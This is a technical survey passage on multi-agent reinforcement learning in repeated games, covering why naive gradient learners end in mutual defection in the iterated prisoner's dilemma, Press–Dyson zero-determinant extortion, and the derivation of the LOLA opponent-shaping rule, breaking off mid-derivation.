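# Opponent-shaping learners versus naive learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

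## Learning agents in repeated games and why naive learners end in mutual defection

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Many of the training methods come from single-agent reinforcement learning. An agent that uses such a method unchanged is a *naive learner*. It tries to increase its own cumulative reward as though the other agents' behaviour would stay the same. An *opponent-shaping* agent accounts for the others' learning and chooses its behaviour to steer what they learn. In this literature, "opponent" means any other player, including one whose interests mostly coincide with the agent's own.

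The difference between opponent-shaping and naive learners matters most in games where each player's own interest conflicts with the joint interest. The field's standard test is one such game, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and naive learners do badly at it.

### The repeated dilemma

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or to defect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, the paper that introduced the shaping method LOLA, used these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

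| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore gets 1 more when both cooperate than when both defect.

In the iterated game, the same players meet repeatedly and see what happened in earlier rounds. Each agent tries to maximize its *discounted return*, the sum of its rewards with the reward $t$ rounds ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually 0.96 for this game, so a reward 25 rounds away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Researchers usually multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$ to get a per-round figure, which is −1 for full cooperation and −2 for full defection.

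A *policy* is the rule that sets the probability of each action given what an agent has seen, and its *parameters* are the adjustable numbers that define the rule. In a large game, these are the weights of a neural network. In the iterated dilemma, a *memory-one policy* needs only five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Examples include *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and always defecting, which sets all five probabilities to zero. Foerster and colleagues cite a proof by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a player with a good memory-one strategy can effectively force the game to be played as a memory-one game, so the limit of one round of memory is less severe than it sounds.

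The restriction to memory-one policies also lets experimenters compute returns and their gradients exactly, without simulating play. Two memory-one policies together define a Markov chain over the four outcomes. If $p_0$ holds the outcome probabilities in the first round, $P$ the probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next, and $r$ one player's four payoffs, that player's per-round value is $(1-\gamma)\,p_0^\top (I-\gamma P)^{-1} r$.

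Payoff scales differ between papers, which causes confusion. *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) adds 2 to every entry, which doesn't change the incentives. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoffs familiar from older tournaments. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses another set.

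| Payoffs in | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 |
| Meulemans and colleagues | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

A score of 1 per round thus means full cooperation in the second row and full defection in the third. The third row is also a slightly different game. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, whereas in the other three rows it always lowers it by 1. Shifting or rescaling the third row's payoffs therefore can't turn them into the first row's.

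### Many equilibria

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. The single-round dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, while the iterated game has infinitely many. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) summarises the folk theorems of game theory, which establish that with a long enough horizon, nearly any payoff a rational player would accept can result from some equilibrium.

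Two of these equilibria recur throughout the literature. In the first, both players always defect and each earns −2 per round. A player who cooperates loses 1 more in that round and gains nothing later, so neither has a reason to switch. In the second, both play tit-for-tat and each earns −1 per round. With a discount factor of 0.96, a player who switches to permanent defection gets 0 once and −2 thereafter, a discounted average of −1.92 per round. Defecting once and then always cooperating averages about −1.04, which is also worse than −1. Both players do better under tit-for-tat, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect that outcome over mutual defection.

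### The naive update

A naive learner climbs the slope of its own return. Write $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ for the two players' parameters, $V^1$ and $V^2$ for their returns, and $\delta$ for the step size. After each stretch of play, both players update:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2), \qquad \theta^2 \leftarrow \theta^2 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

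Each player differentiates only with respect to its own parameters and treats the other player's as constants. Both players then update their parameters, so this assumption is false at every step.

Where nobody can compute the slope exactly, the agent estimates it from play with a *policy gradient*. In words: make each action more likely in proportion to how much better than expected things went after it. In the version that Foerster and colleagues use,

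$$\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\nabla_{\theta^1} \log \pi^1(u_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R_t - b(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi^1(u_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken in the situation $s_t$, $R_t$ is the discounted reward from that round on, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the return that the agent would expect from that situation anyway.

The return $R_t$ reflects everything the opponent does later in the same episode, so a naive learner can discover that tit-for-tat punishes defection. But $R_t$ does not include the effect of current play on the opponent's policy after its next update.

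### When the slope points to cooperation

Suppose the opponent reacts only to one's last move. It cooperates with probability $p$ after cooperation and $q$ after defection, and $r = p - q$ measures how much one's own move matters to it. Now cooperate slightly more often. Each extra unit of cooperation costs 1 at once. In the next round the opponent is $r$ more likely to cooperate, which is worth $2r$, discounted by $\gamma$. If one's own policy answers that with still more cooperation, the same trade repeats on the same terms. The return therefore rises with one's own rate of cooperation exactly when

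$$2\gamma r - 1 > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{1}{2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.52.$$

Wolfe and Plotkin derive the undiscounted form of this condition. A reactive learner has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates and another after the other player defects. If cooperation costs $c$ and gives the other player $b$, the learner's payoff slopes for these two probabilities share the factor $br - c$, so the learner raises both or lowers both.

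An opponent that often cooperates can still lead a learner to defect. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 50% after defection, then $r = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Cooperating once lowers the learner's immediate payoff by 1 and raises its later payoff by only 0.77. Against tit-for-tat, where $r = 1$, the same move raises later payoff by 1.92.

Random starting policies rarely meet this condition. If $p$ and $q$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs with $p - q > 0.52$ form a triangle in the unit square with an area of about 0.11, so the first step moves toward cooperation in about 11% of cases. Both players' policies lie in the triangle, and so both players start toward cooperation, a little over 1% of the time.

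In simulations of 2,500 gradient learners who all play each other, Wolfe and Plotkin found that forgiveness ($q$) collapses first. If $p$ is high, a falling $q$ raises $r$, so for a while the population can become more reciprocal as it becomes less forgiving. What happens next depends on how willing the agents still are to answer cooperation with cooperation. When all agents had the same learning rate, the population went on to unconditional defection.

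Learners get stuck at that end point. Against an opponent that never cooperates, $r$ is zero, so each unit of cooperation loses 1 and brings nothing back. A slightly reciprocal opponent would not help either, since at $r = 0.1$ cooperating returns 0.19, less than the 1 it loses. One of the learners would have to jump past the threshold, but gradient ascent takes small steps. The learner also gets no information about how best to respond to cooperation, because its opponent never cooperates.

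### What naive pairs do in experiments

Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners with exact gradients. The final reward averaged −1.98 per round, with a standard deviation of 0.14. One fully cooperative pair and 49 fully defecting pairs would give exactly those figures, so one pair may have learned to cooperate. With sampled policy gradients the average was again −1.98, but with no visible spread, which is consistent with players who defect but still cooperate at random about 2% of the time. Lee and colleagues reran the exact-gradient comparison in 2026 and also got −1.98.

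The result holds for quite different learners. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained pairs of small language models on the game, with each model choosing a move by producing a single token. All five pairs ended at 1.00 each, the payoff for mutual defection. They did so even though the payoffs made cooperation easier to sustain than the usual ones do. A cooperative move gives the other player 3 and lowers the mover's own payoff by 1, so $r$ need only exceed about a third. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) had earlier varied the payoffs and found that policy-gradient learners cooperated robustly only once cooperation was the dominant move and the game was no longer a dilemma. They attributed this to *basins of attraction*, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to a given outcome. Constant defection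 is a simple policy, and its basin is often larger than that of any policy that maintains cooperation.

If basins of attraction explain why naive learners defect, then defection is a tendency from random starts, and learners with other starts or other rules should sometimes cooperate, as they do. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a class of payoffs for which only full cooperation and full defection are stable. If learning from some start reached cooperation, it also did so from any start closer to tit-for-tat. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proves more generally that a wide class of learning rules converges locally to strict equilibria of repeated games, in which any unilateral deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. A pair that starts near a cooperative equilibrium of this kind can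 therefore stay there.

The outcome also depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and mostly takes the best one, behaves differently from gradient ascent. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners in self-play can reach Pavlov, a cooperative strategy that repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The learning rate can also change the outcome. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, drawing each agent's rate at random from a wide range led to generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, and to nearly the best collective payoff. Slow learners remained highly reciprocal until all the agents had stopped forgiving, and by then reciprocating increased an agent's payoff.

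Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) isolate this effect most cleanly in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*. Their agents update action values in batches and remember one round. For a middle range of discount factors, the game has both an all-defect equilibrium and a cooperative one, grim trigger, in which a defection ends cooperation. Changing how gradually the agents adopt new values preserves both equilibria but changes how often learning reaches each. Slower adoption favours cooperation under some parameters and defection under others.

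### Two separate problems

Meulemans and colleagues distinguish two problems with naive learning in games. The first is *non-stationarity*, meaning that an agent's environment changes because it includes other agents that are learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) formalizes this by showing that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the rules of the game stay the same, which voids the convergence guarantees of single-agent methods. The second is *equilibrium selection*, meaning that learning may converge to a bad equilibrium. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for AI systems deployed among people and institutions that adapt to them.

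The dilemma mostly shows the second problem. The other standard test games bring out the two in different proportions.

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One wins 1 if the coins match, and the other wins 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is for both to play 50/50. The naive learners of Foerster and colleagues failed to converge even though this was the only equilibrium. They drifted into nearly deterministic play, which the other side could then exploit, and average rewards varied across runs with a standard deviation of 0.37.

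In **Chicken**, two drivers head for each other and choose to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight wins if the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get the worst payoff. The game has two pure equilibria, each favouring one player, and every naive pair in the experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues settled in one of them.

In Stag Hunt, hunting a stag gives the highest reward, but only if both players do it, while hunting a hare gives a smaller reward and needs no partner. Both-stag and both-hare are equilibria, so neither player has a reason to cheat a partner who hunts stag, and the only difficulty is trusting the partner to do so. Even so, nine in ten of the naive language-model pairs ended up hunting hare.

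Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the **Coin Game** to extend the dilemma to a setting where cooperating takes a sequence of moves. A red and a blue player move around a small grid and pick up red and blue coins. Taking any coin gives a player 1 point, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Both players average zero if they collect coins regardless of colour, as the naive pairs of Foerster and colleagues did. The original version has one coin on the grid at a time, while Lee and colleagues use two coins on a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around.

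In both problems, an agent's moves become part of the experience from which the others compute their next updates. As Meulemans and colleagues note, the agent can therefore influence the changes that make its environment unstable. The naive update has no term for this influence.

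## Leading and extorting an adaptive opponent (2001–2012)

The oldest account of how one player can profit from another's adaptation comes from economics. In the model of Heinrich von Stackelberg, a *leader* commits to a course of action, and a *follower* observes the commitment and chooses the best reply. The standard example has two firms deciding how much to produce. A firm that can fix its quantity first may earn much more than it would if both chose at once. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains the advantage with a small game (the row player's payoff comes first):

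| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player chooses Up, which pays 1 more than Down against either column. The column player expects this and chooses Left, so each gets 1. If the row player can instead commit to Down before the column player moves, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player gets 2.

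The row player can get an even higher average payoff by committing to a random policy. If it commits to Down with probability 0.51, the column player expects 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so it still chooses Right. The row player then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the probability approaches 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the column player is indifferent and could reply Left, which would leave the row player with 0.5. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that when the best commitment has to be random, the follower generically has another best reply that hurts the leader.

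According to Conitzer, the leader gains the advantage only if it cannot back out and the follower sees the commitment before moving. Merely announcing Down would fail, because the column player knows that the row player would always gain 1 by switching to Up.

### Bully and Godfather

A player can commit to a policy against a naive learner without announcing it. If the player holds the policy fixed for long enough, the learner finds a good reply from its own rewards. Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, built two leader strategies on this principle. They had in mind bidders in US spectrum auctions, who are not allowed to negotiate openly but can threaten to retaliate in one market for a rival's bid in another.

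Their first strategy, Bully, always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff, assuming the follower makes its best reply. The second, Godfather, starts from a pair of actions that gives both players more than their *security level*, the payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. It plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent plays the other half. If the opponent deviates, Godfather holds it to its security level in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Godfather is tit-for-tat.

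Littman and Stone matched both strategies against two kinds of Q-learner. One had no memory and kept a single value for each action. The other remembered its own previous move and could value actions differently depending on whether it had just cooperated or defected. The learners made a random move 10% of the time, and each match ran for 30,000 rounds. The table shows average scores over the last 5,000 rounds, and its last three columns give the leader's scores. "Assurance" is a version of Stag Hunt, and every game pays each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

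| Game | Two memoryless learners | Bully against either learner | Godfather against the memoryless learner | Godfather against the learner with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Assurance | 1.43 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.81 |
| Chicken | 2.45 | 3.37 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

In Chicken, Bully always goes straight, which scores 3.5 against an opponent that swerves. Bully's score matched what it would get if the learner swerved on every move except its random ones, so the learner had fully learned to swerve. The learner itself averaged just under 1.5. In assurance, Bully's commitment to one action helped both players, because its best fixed action there is to cooperate.

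Bully achieved nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. The follower's best reply to any fixed action is to defect, so a leader gains only by committing to a rule that reacts to what the follower does. Godfather is such a rule, but it worked reliably only on the learner with memory. Godfather punishes a defection one round later. The memoryless learner assigns the same future value to either move, so defecting seems better whether Godfather is cooperating (5 against 3) or defecting (1 against 0). The learner with memory can learn that cooperating puts it in a better position for the next round. Even then, the margin was small. With the discount factor of 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30 to the learner, and defecting once before returning to cooperation is worth 29.3.

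Leading also depends on the opponent following. Littman and Stone reported no matches between leaders, but noted that two Bullies in Chicken would both go straight forever. They also doubted that tit-for-tat was the best strategy against a Q-learner. A cleverer leader might teach the memoryless learner to cooperate, exploit it for several rounds, and then return to cooperating. Designing that cycle would require knowing the learner's exact update rule and its parameters.

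### How one player can tie two scores together

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a much stronger form of control, in which a memory-one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

The game between players X and Y has no last round and no discounting, so first moves don't matter and X's policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: $p_1$ after both cooperated, $p_2$ after only X cooperated, $p_3$ after only Y cooperated, and $p_4$ after both defected. For these outcomes, in the same order, X's payoffs are $S_X = (3,0,5,1)$ and Y's are $S_Y = (3,5,0,1)$.

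Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that follows how often X cooperates. After a round in which X cooperated, her probability of cooperating goes from 1 to $p_1$ or $p_2$. After a round in which she defected, it goes from 0 to $p_3$ or $p_4$. The expected changes are therefore

$$\tilde p = (p_1 - 1,\; p_2 - 1,\; p_3,\; p_4).$$

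Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because a probability can't keep rising or falling. If $v$ holds the long-run share of rounds with each outcome, then $v \cdot \tilde p = 0$. Now let X choose her four probabilities so that $\tilde p = \alpha S_X + \beta S_Y + \gamma \mathbf{1}$ for some numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Since $v \cdot S_X$ is X's average score $s_X$, and likewise for Y, it follows that

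$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = 0.$$

The argument does not depend on Y's policy, so the relation holds even if Y remembers the last thousand rounds or changes its policy at every move.

Press and Dyson's own proof uses a determinant. In it, $v$ is the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that the two policies produce. Using Cramer's rule, they show that for any four numbers $f$, the product $v \cdot f$ is proportional to a 4 × 4 determinant $D(p,q,f)$. One of its columns is $\tilde p$, which depends only on X's policy. Another depends only on Y's policy $q$, and the last column is $f$ itself. Dividing by $D(p,q,\mathbf{1})$ makes the outcome shares add up to 1, which gives

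$$\alpha s_X + \beta s_Y + \gamma = \frac{D(p,q,\;\alpha S_X + \beta S_Y + \gamma \mathbf{1})}{D(p,q,\mathbf{1})}.$$

When X sets $\tilde p$ equal to the last column of the upper determinant, two columns are identical and the determinant is zero, which is why these strategies are called *zero-determinant strategies*. Not every choice of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ works, because the four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

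With $\alpha = 0$, X can fix Y's average score at any value from 1 to 3, whatever Y does. For example, the policy (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds Y to an average of 2. If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in two thirds of the rounds, and Y gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. If Y always defects, X cooperates in a quarter of the rounds, and Y gets 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 2. A naive learner facing this policy has a zero gradient, because changing its own policy doesn't change its average score. Press came across the strategies because of this property. In Press and Dyson (2012), *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"*, a discussion on the website Edge, he recounts that his computer search for stable policies kept crashing because his program assumed that each player's policy affects that player's own score.

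X can't set her own score this way, but she can reward Y for any behavior she chooses by switching slowly between policies that give him different scores. Press and Dyson suggest making Y's score depend on some arbitrary property of his last 1,000 moves, which would guide him towards learning to play moves with that property.

### Extortion with a factor of three

Define a player's *surplus* as the average score above the mutual-defection payoff, here 1. An extortioner chooses a factor $\chi$ greater than 1 and enforces

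$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1).$$

To do so, X sets $\tilde p = \varphi\,[(S_X - 1) - \chi(S_Y - 1)]$, where $\varphi$ scales how strongly she reacts. For $\chi = 3$, any positive $\varphi$ up to 1/13 gives valid probabilities. Press and Dyson take the midpoint, 1/26:

| Last round | X's surplus minus 3 × Y's surplus | X's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
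| Only X cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

Suppose Y always cooperates. X stops cooperating with probability 2/13 per round and resumes with probability 7/26, so on average she cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. X averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y averages 7 × 3/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, in the ratio 3 to 1. X earns more than the 3 each player would get from mutual cooperation, and Y earns much less.

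In a finite match the relation is only approximate. Over $N$ rounds, X's probability of cooperating can't change by more than 1 in total, so the expected value of $s_X - 1 - 3(s_Y - 1)$ is within $26/N$ of zero, or within 0.026 for 1,000 rounds.

X earns more with a larger factor, up to a limit of 13/3, or about 4.33. But as the factor grows, the most Y can earn falls towards 1, which Y could get by always defecting, so X has to leave Y some reason to cooperate.

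### Why a learner gives in and a strategist may not

Y's surplus is always a third of X's, so Y can raise its own score only by raising X's score three times as much. If Y never cooperates, both get 1. If Y cooperates at random in half the rounds, it gets 1.52 and X gets 2.56. Y's best reply is to cooperate fully, so a learner that considers only its own score has no incentive to cooperate less.

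Y's payoff rises as Y cooperates more, even starting from constant defection, where pairs of naive learners get stuck. Suppose Y cooperates once after a round of mutual defection and then defects again. Cooperating lowers Y's payoff by 1 in that round. X then cooperates in the next round with probability 7/26, and after each round in which she cooperates, she does so again with probability 1/2. On average, Y's move leads to 7/13 additional rounds of cooperation by X, each worth 4 more to a defecting Y than mutual defection. Y's expected gain is therefore 28/13, or about 2.15, which exceeds the initial loss of 1.

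Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5 and an opponent that changed its policy in small steps that raised its own score. They ran ten versions that differed in how easily the opponent could change each part of its policy. All ten, and many more runs after them, ended at the extortioner's maximum, with the extortioner (X) scoring 3.94 and the opponent (Y) scoring 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that every such series of steps leads there. The exploited learner still scores more than the 1 it would get against another naive learner if both ended up defecting.

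An opponent who knows that X can change her policy can instead keep defecting and wait for her to lower the factor. This reduces the opponent's score by 0.91 per round and X's by 2.73. Press and Dyson say such a player has a *theory of mind* about X, and they compare the situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects it. Refusing makes sense only if X is paying attention, because if she has fixed her policy and, in their phrase, "gone to lunch", Y loses points without getting a lower factor.

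So X's advantage over a thinking opponent depends on her commitment, just as the row player's did in Conitzer's game. This is consistent with an experiment in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), which paired people with computer players. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate program earned more than a generous one. More than half of the extortionate players ended with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation gives. An opponent who refuses extortion can try to commit too, and *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) studies "unbending" strategies as a way to restore fair reciprocity.

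Press and Dyson suggest that players who both know about zero-determinant strategies make a treaty in which each sets the other's score to 3. Neither can then gain by defecting, since neither controls their own score. Each can also punish a breach by lowering the other's score.

### Extortioners in a population

Press and Dyson called the opponent that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score "evolutionary". In the Edge discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word because such a player adapts, while evolution happens to populations. The difference affects how well extortion does, because in a population a successful strategy spreads and starts to meet copies of itself. When two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's surplus has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Each then earns 1, the same as two unconditional defectors.

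Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies and occasionally try new ones. Extortioners did well only in very small populations, where outscoring the few other players matters more than scoring well. With the payoffs used in the simulations, extortion lost this advantage once the population passed about ten. In larger populations extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation emerge. They spread by chance among unconditional defectors, whose scores they match, and once defectors were rare, Pavlov took over.

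When the two players came from separate populations, the outcome depended on which population adapted faster. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them. If both adapted at the same rate, neither could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted much faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later settled on extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Slow adaptation worked as a commitment, because a host that adapted quickly would have switched to constant defection as soon as its symbionts cooperated, destroying the cooperation it benefited from.

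Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that other zero-determinant strategies, called *generous*, do well in large populations. Either both players get the mutual-cooperation payoff, or the generous player falls further below it than the opponent does. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such policy cooperates with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 and always falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent. A constant defector gets 1.89 against it, which is more than the generous player's 0.78 but less than the 3 the defector would have earned by cooperating.

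Simulated populations of 100 that started with extortion evolved towards generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every memory-one policy, all but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous strategies than expected by chance. In a population of 100, however, a generous zero-determinant strategy resists replacement under weak selection only if its shortfall is at most about twice the opponent's.

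A tournament they ran in 2012 shows the same contrast between scoring well and winning matches. It had 19 entrants, according to the Axelrod library's *Overview of strategies*, documentation for a software collection of such strategies. The policy with probabilities 1, 1/8, 1 and 1/4 came first in average score but sixteenth in matches won, according to the library's *Overview of past Tournaments*. Dyson pointed out that the extortionate entry won many matches but had a low score. But tournament rankings depend heavily on which strategies enter. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

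### Replying to a forecast

Bully, Godfather and the extortioner all follow rules that a person worked out in advance. Agents that learn to extort came a decade later. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, had already changed the naive update to account for the opponent's learning.

In a game with two actions each, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that the row and column players choose their first action, and let $V_r$ and $V_c$ be their expected payoffs. A naive row player follows the slope of $V_r$ at the current $\beta$. Zhang and Lesser's learner first forecasts where the column player's own slope will take it, and then follows the slope of $V_r$ at that point:

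$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta\,\partial_\alpha V_r\big(\alpha,\; \beta + \gamma\,\partial_\beta V_c(\alpha,\beta)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is how far ahead the learner looks (not the discount factor). With $\gamma = 0$ this is the naive update.

In matching pennies, naive learners cycle, and the forecast fixes this. Let $a$ and $b$ be the distances of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the equilibrium at one half. For very small steps, naive learners follow $\dot a = 4b$ and $\dot b = -4a$, so they circle the equilibrium. If both players forecast, the equations become $\dot a = 4b - 16\gamma a$ and $\dot b = -4a - 16\gamma b$. The new terms pull both players inward, so they spiral into the equilibrium.

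Zhang and Lesser proved that, for small enough $\gamma$, play converges to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game, even if only one player forecasts and the other learns naively. The update requires the opponent's current policy and slope, so they also built a practical version that uses only the learner's own rewards and replaces the forecast with a term that damps changes in policy. In a simulated network of 100 agents that passed tasks to each other, tasks took an average of 24.9 time units with this version, compared with 30.3 and 34.3 with two rival learning rules.

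In the single-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the opponent does, so forecasting changes nothing and the players still converge to mutual defection.

The learner also treats its forecast of the opponent's next policy as a constant when it computes its slope. Yet the column player's slope, $\partial_\beta V_c(\alpha,\beta)$, depends on $\alpha$, so the row player's current policy affects where the column player will go next. Zhang and Lesser's update omits that dependence, so the learner responds to the opponent's next policy without trying to change it.

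## LOLA, the first learner to steer another learner's update (2017–2018)

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, accounts for how an agent's own policy affects its opponent's next update, which Zhang and Lesser's update leaves out. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy to make the opponent's update more favorable to itself. Foerster and colleagues, who developed LOLA at OpenAI and the University of Oxford, believed it was the first method in multi-agent reinforcement learning that aimed to shape how other agents learn.

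Some earlier agents had reciprocated, but only because their designers built reciprocity in. Lerer and Peysakhovich, for example, trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy and programmed their agent to switch between the two. LOLA's rule does not specify reciprocity. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results from machine learning, reports that the LOLA researchers were surprised when their agents arrived at tit-for-tat.

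### Deriving the rule

Where a naive agent 1 would climb $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$, a LOLA agent tries to increase its return after the opponent's next naive step:

$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2), \qquad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\eta$ is the *look-ahead rate*, the step size that agent 1 assumes agent 2 will use. If the step is small, it changes agent 1's return by approximately

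$$\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1 \cdot \Delta\theta^2.$$

Agent 1 adds this first-order change to its current return $V^1$ and differentiates the sum with respect to its own parameters. Both factors in the product depend on $\theta^1$, so the product rule gives three terms in all:

$$\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 \;+\; \big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)\,\Delta\theta^2 \;+\; \eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$$

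The first term is the naive slope. The middle one is, to first order, the correction that Zhang and Lesser's forecast makes. Foerster and colleagues dropped it because they wanted to focus on shaping the direction of the opponent's learning, and they left its effect to future work. (It turned out to matter: *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores it to make shaping stable.) With agent 1's own step size $\delta$, the LOLA update is therefore

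$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2\big)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1.$$

The factor $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how agent 1's return changes when agent 2's parameters change, so it points in the direction of change in agent 2's parameters that raises agent 1's return fastest. The factor $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how the gradient of agent 2's own return, and so agent 2's next step, changes when agent 1's parameters change. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), calls the agents Alice and Bob and describes the product as a measure of how Alice can change Bob's learning step so that her rewards increase.

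If either factor is zero, the update is naive. This happens in the single-round prisoner's dilemma because agent 2's slope doesn't depend on agent 1's policy, so LOLA agents defect there, as forecasting agents do. Shaping in the dilemma requires repeated rounds and a policy that responds to the other player's earlier moves.

The rule also requires a lot of information. Agent 1 needs agent 2's parameters and, since $V^2$ appears in the formula, agent 2's payoffs. It must also assume that agent 2 is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA.

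### A worked example

Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 copies a share $r$ of that cooperation: after agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 cooperates with probability $r$, and after agent 2 defects, it defects. Over a long game without discounting, agent 1 cooperates in a share $ry$ of the rounds. With the payoffs of Foerster and colleagues, each act of cooperation costs the cooperator 1 and gives the other player 2, starting from −2 each, so the returns are

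$$V^1 = 2y - ry - 2, \qquad V^2 = 2ry - y - 2.$$

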